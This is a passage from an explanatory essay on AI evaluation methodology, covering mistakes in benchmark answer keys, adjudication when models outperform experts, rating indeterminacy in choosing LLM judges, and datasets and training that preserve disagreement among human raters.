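This order is useful because an auditor who starts with the model's answer might judge the question by whether the model got it right. The three labels also lead to different remedies. On two of the benchmarks, the auditors repaired faulty questions where they could, for instance by adding a missing condition. They excluded faulty questions on the other four. Exclusion may make the test easier if hard questions are more likely to contain mistakes, while repair keeps those questions in.

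### When models outperform their raters

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less. The best AI agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. With so few problems, each mistake in the answer key can lower a model's score by two percentage points. Three such mistakes would make the error rate of an agent this good look like 8% instead of 2%.

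Wrong gold answers become more important as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, the model's errors are independent of them, and two wrong answers never match:

| Model's true accuracy | Answers that the key marks as wrong | Share of these in which the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 6.0% | 83% |

Rechecking the answers marked wrong will mostly confirm a weak model's failures, but for a very strong model it will mostly reveal mistakes in the answer key. It also takes much less work for a very strong model because there are fewer answers to recheck. No model can score much above 95% on this test, so its results can't distinguish an excellent model from a perfect one.

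Rechecking only the answers marked wrong is biased in the model's favour, as in discrepant analysis, because it can raise the score but never lower it. The bias should be smaller when answers are long numbers, since a model and an expert are unlikely to reach the same number through different mistakes, but they could still make the same mistake. Many of the problems in TheoPhysEval adapt calculations from published papers, so an error in a paper could affect both the expert's solution and the model's. Rechecking a few matching answers, preferably by another method of calculation, would test for this. The evaluator should also rescore every model after correcting the key, because a weaker model may have matched the original wrong answer.

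Some disputed questions have more than one correct answer. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems in TheoPhysEval that didn't fully specify which conventions to use. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept every convention that had appeared in their runs. This is fair to the models they tested, but a later model could be marked wrong for using another legitimate convention. They also warn that other ambiguities may remain.

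Adjudication has to change when the model outperforms the adjudicator. If experts voted on whether the model or the answer key was right, they could easily outvote a correct answer. But checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so an expert can use the model's explanation to find the step where they went wrong, then redo that step or test it numerically. The check should produce evidence that doesn't depend on the model's explanation, since people can be persuaded by a wrong argument. In the dose example, a doctor who had missed the error could still confirm it by looking up the dose.

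This is harder for judgments that nobody can look up or calculate, such as whether an agent's plan is safe. As with human raters, mistakes in the gold scores make a perfect judge look worse than it is, and a judge that shares those mistakes can look better. An evaluator who picks the judge that agrees most with the gold scores could therefore choose the worse one. Gold tasks with a planted error, or with a swapped clause as in TenetBench, help because their correct labels don't depend on what raters can notice.

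## Studies of disagreement that is not error

Whether a dose is wrong doesn't depend on who rates the answer, but some items are indeterminate, meaning that the rubric allows more than one defensible score. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a poem, and it replies, "This is bad. Start again." One rater calls the reply toxic because it is needlessly hurtful. Another thinks it is harsh but honest. If the rubric defines toxic replies only as rude or disrespectful ones, both raters have applied it correctly. The main objection to both gold tasks and adjudication is that, on indeterminate items, a single settled score treats a reasonable view as a mistake. The argument over definitive marks in English exams was about the same problem.

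Gold tasks can select raters for their opinions. Suppose three of the ten gold tasks in a qualification test are indeterminate, and their gold scores reflect a lenient view. A strict rater who misses those three must get all of the other seven right to reach a pass mark of 7. With a 95% chance of getting each one right, the strict rater will pass only 70% of the time, while an equally accurate lenient rater will almost always pass. The raters who remain will agree with each other more often, which the evaluator may mistake for better quality.

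Voting can also suppress a legitimate view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on hateful and offensive posts, cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when a statement targets a group that few raters belong to. If one rater in ten belongs to the group and three people rate each statement, group members will be the majority for only about 3% of statements. Some of these disagreements may come from knowledge instead of values. A rater who recognises an obscure slur has relevant knowledge, like the rater who looked up the dose.

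### One answer or every defensible answer

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how indeterminate items affect the choice of an LLM judge. Evaluators usually ask raters to pick the one option that fits best, which is called a forced choice. They can instead ask for a response set, which is every option that could reasonably apply.

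The table shows how the two can lead to different conclusions about the reply to the poet. The figures for people are shares of a large group of raters, and those for the judges are shares of repeated runs.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice: "toxic" | Response set includes "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 40% | 25% | 35% | 60% |
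| Judge A | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Judge B | 35% | 40% | 25% | 60% | 60% |

When people find both options reasonable, they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and choose "not toxic". Judge B chooses "toxic" in the same situation. Judge A therefore matches people perfectly when the judges are scored on forced choices, and Judge B's most common answer counts as wrong. When they are scored on response sets, Judge B is the perfect match. If a developer wants to block replies that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, Judge B would correctly block this one and Judge A would let it through.

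Forced choices alone can't reveal the difference. If 35% of people choose "toxic", the share who would accept that label could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues describe the process as

$$O = F(E\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the distribution of response sets that people would give if they worked carefully, $E$ describes their mistakes, and $F$ describes how they pick one option when several seem reasonable. The evaluator sees only $O$, the distribution of forced choices.

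The researchers compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as the toxicity of comments and the factual consistency of summaries. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives the example of estimating what share of summaries are fluent. One forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate.

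The 31% is the worst case, and it partly reflects how the researchers defined good performance. They assessed the judges on tasks that used response sets, which favours using response sets to choose a judge. Forced choice is a more suitable test if a developer wants to predict the single label most people would pick.

The researchers also simulated the human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They varied how often a person who chose the negative option would have accepted the positive one too. In the example above, this rate is 38%, or 25 of the 65 people who chose "not toxic". At rates up to about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. That measure compared the whole distribution of answers instead of the majority label. We don't know how often real raters exceed this level.

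Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option for items on which both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings without it. If forced-choice ratings already exist, the evaluator can ask some raters to answer both with and without the option, then use the results to adjust the remaining ratings. A sample of 100 to 200 paired answers worked almost as well as collecting ratings with the option for every item. Without a strict definition, raters may use "maybe" for answers they haven't bothered to check.

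### Datasets that keep every rating

Some researchers publish the individual ratings instead of settling on one rating per item. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. After the researchers excluded 19 raters for low-quality work, each conversation had 104 ratings. The dataset identifies each rater by a code and includes separate ratings from safety experts, along with the experts' reasons, so users can see where the experts and the other raters differ.

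Even with 104 ratings, estimates for a single conversation are imprecise. If half the raters call the conversation unsafe, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. For a comparison between two groups of 52 raters, it is about 19 points, so only large differences would be clear.

Later datasets cover more items and countries. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes D3code, a dataset in which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged the offensiveness of 4,554 items. The raters were balanced by age and gender.

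Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how groups differ. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. The responses came from a model without safety filtering. After accounting for other characteristics, the researchers found these differences:

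| Comparison | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 18% lower for toxicity, 21% lower for stereotypical bias |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | 28% higher for sensitivity, 27% higher for emotional awareness |
| Black participants compared with White participants | 58% higher for sensitivity, 44% higher for emotional awareness |
| People aged 51 to 60 compared with younger people | 41% lower for helpfulness |

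These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself. Raters within each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Replacing one overall label with one for each gender would therefore still hide most of the disagreement.

Ali and colleagues also report that raters disagreed in 85% of cases, but this figure counts any difference on the five-point scale. Suppose three raters have the same view of a response, and each gives it a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. At least one score will differ from the others 84% of the time. A high rate of disagreement on a fine scale is therefore weak evidence that people hold conflicting values.

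Better evidence comes from testing whether a rater's background helps predict the rating. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a model that uses both the rater's group and the group a comment targets, which improved the prediction of toxicity ratings on two datasets. Random slips would not depend on the rater's group, so this gain suggests that some of the disagreement is systematic. It doesn't show whether the groups differ in their values, their knowledge or their reading of the rubric.

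### Training on preserved disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested what happens to a model trained on such ratings. They trained seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They handled disagreement in five ways and measured how much the models' toxicity changed:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
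| Mean, rounded to the nearest score | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater's score only | −0.146 |
| Only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But it also provided about three times as many training examples (5,475 ratings, compared with at most 1,761 combined scores). Using only the items with full agreement left about 260 examples, which may explain the poor result in the last row.

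The second row weakens the claim that preserving disagreement caused the improvement, because the mean achieved 95% of the reduction with a single score per item. The majority vote was hardly better than one rater's score, perhaps because three raters using a five-point scale often produce no majority. This experiment is therefore stronger evidence against majority voting than for keeping the full distribution.

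Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model better reflects different views. If most people found a blunt style acceptable, a model that reflected their opinions would sometimes be blunt. To test whether training preserves a range of views, researchers would need to compare the model's behaviour with the range of human ratings.

### More items or more raters per item

Collecting a distribution of labels costs more than collecting one label, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more raters per item. Korn and Welty studied this choice with a simulator based on real datasets. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably they could detect a difference between two models with each combination.

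One study found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to capture the range of opinion, which often takes more than ten. It also found that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator balances the number of items against the number of raters per item. Adding items helps more when the aim is to match the majority label, while adding raters per item helps more when the aim is to match the whole distribution of labels.

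An example shows why, when models are scored against the majority label, it is better to rate more items than to collect more ratings per item. Suppose 80% of people would give the majority label on every item. On 10% of items, only model A matches that label, and on 5%, only model B does, so A is 5 points better. With 1,000 items and one rater each, mistaken or minority ratings shrink the expected gap to 3 points, but its standard error is only 1.2 points. With 200 items and five raters each, the expected gap is 4.4 points, but the standard error is 2.7. The first design detects the difference more reliably, even though its labels are noisier.

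The result reverses for some measures of the whole distribution. Suppose 70% of people would call each reply toxic. One model correctly predicts 70%, and another predicts 100%. The evaluator measures the average distance between each prediction and the share of raters who said "toxic":

| Raters per item | Average distance for the model that predicts 70% | Average distance for the model that predicts 100% |
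|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 points | 30 points |
| 3 | 21 points | 30 points |
| 5 | 17 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 30 points |

With one rater per item, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, so the overconfident model looks better than the perfect one. Adding more items would only make this wrong result more certain. Three raters are enough to rank the models correctly here, but the perfect model still appears to be off by 21 points. Squaring the distances before averaging them would also avoid the reversal, even with one rater per item.

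Korn and Welty's figure of 1,000 ratings doesn't suit every evaluation either, because detecting a difference half as large typically takes about four times as many items.

### Mistakes among the preserved ratings

Keeping every rating also keeps the mistakes. If an answer gives a wrong dose and 60% of raters overlook it, collecting 100 ratings will show fairly precisely how many people overlook the error, but that doesn't make the answer 60% safe. DICES evidently didn't treat every rating as a legitimate opinion, since it excluded 15% of its raters.

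Kraus and Kroll use the type of task to decide which disagreements to keep. They distinguish three types:

- **Manifest content** is directly observable, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement usually means that someone made a mistake.
- **Latent patterns** require interpretation, but guidelines can define them well. An image may still be ambiguous.
- **Latent projective content** requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience, for example to decide whether a statement is sexist.

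They recommend resolving disagreements of the first type and preserving legitimate ones in the other two. They also warn that raters still make careless errors on subjective tasks, and suggest a pilot study to find out whether disagreements come from mistakes, unclear instructions or personal judgment. In a Stanford HAI article, Gordon, a developer of a method that lets evaluators choose whose views a model should represent, draws a similar distinction between labeling a picture "cat" or "dog", where disagreement is often a simple mistake, and judging toxicity, where people genuinely disagree.

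The type of task is a useful starting point, but one item can involve both kinds of disagreement. Two raters may disagree about whether a medical answer is too blunt while both overlook that it gives the wrong dose. If the rubric asked about facts and tone separately, the evaluator could adjudicate the factual answers and keep the distribution of tone ratings.

Another approach is to count the dissenting raters. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, selected items on which at least two raters disagreed with the majority, because two careless errors on the same item are less likely than one. If five raters each have an independent 10% chance of a careless error on a yes-or-no item, at least one errs on 41% of items, but at least two err on only 8%.

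This filter removes isolated slips but not errors that are easy to make. If each of five raters has a 40% chance of noticing a wrong dose, they split three to two 58% of the time. That split looks like a real difference of opinion if only the vote counts are considered.

Language models may not identify these differences reliably either. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict how human ratings would be distributed for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On items with high disagreement, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers beat comparable models without that training in only 18% of comparisons. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped the models without that training. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a judge can predict where people disagree just because it predicts the majority label well.

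The most informative test is to show raters the relevant evidence and ask them to rate the item again. In the medical example, the evaluator could show each rater the correct dose. If those who gave a 5 now give a 1, they had overlooked the error. If raters still differ after seeing the same facts and understanding the rubric the same way, a difference in values becomes more likely. As in the discussion experiments, the final ratings should be private, and raters should be able to say that both scores are defensible.

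In the study of eye photographs described earlier, more than half of the disagreements that the specialist examined concerned something a colleague could point out, such as a missed microaneurysm or dust on the lens. This gives a rough measure of how common correctable errors can be, but it can't be applied to toxicity ratings, because unclear definitions and matters of taste made agreement less likely in the discussion experiments.

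Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that human errors affected the ranking of LLM judges less than forced choice did. But they assumed that the judges' differences from people were unrelated to the people's mistakes, which is false if a judge overlooks the same wrong doses as the raters. The researchers also found that errors mostly in one direction could greatly distort estimates of how common a problem is, even when they didn't change the ranking.

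### What the mean leaves out

Averaging discards most of the distribution of ratings, as adjudication does, so indeterminate items aren't a reason to replace adjudication with averaging. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 3 and 5, even though all the raters in the first case consider the reply middling and those in the second hold opposite views.

Kraus and Kroll's own survey shows the problem. They asked people whether a chatbot question called for a subjective or value-based answer, coded "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "no" as 3, and averaged about 16 responses per question. A mean of 2 could come from 16 people who said "maybe", or from eight who said "yes" and eight who said "no". The mean loses less information when there are only two options, because it then shows what share of people chose each one, but it still doesn't show who chose which option or whether they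 would have accepted the other.

Gold tasks can include some items that have no single correct score by accepting several scores, as exam boards do when they list the acceptable marks for an answer. If experts consider both 3 and 4 defensible, the task can still catch a rater who gives a 1. But the task is useless if every available score is defensible, as both "toxic" and "not toxic" are for the reply to the poet.

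Adjudication can also end with more than one score. After examining the reply, an adjudicator could record that both labels are defensible and keep the original ratings with that decision. For the answer with the wrong dose, the adjudicator would record a 1 and note that two raters missed the error.
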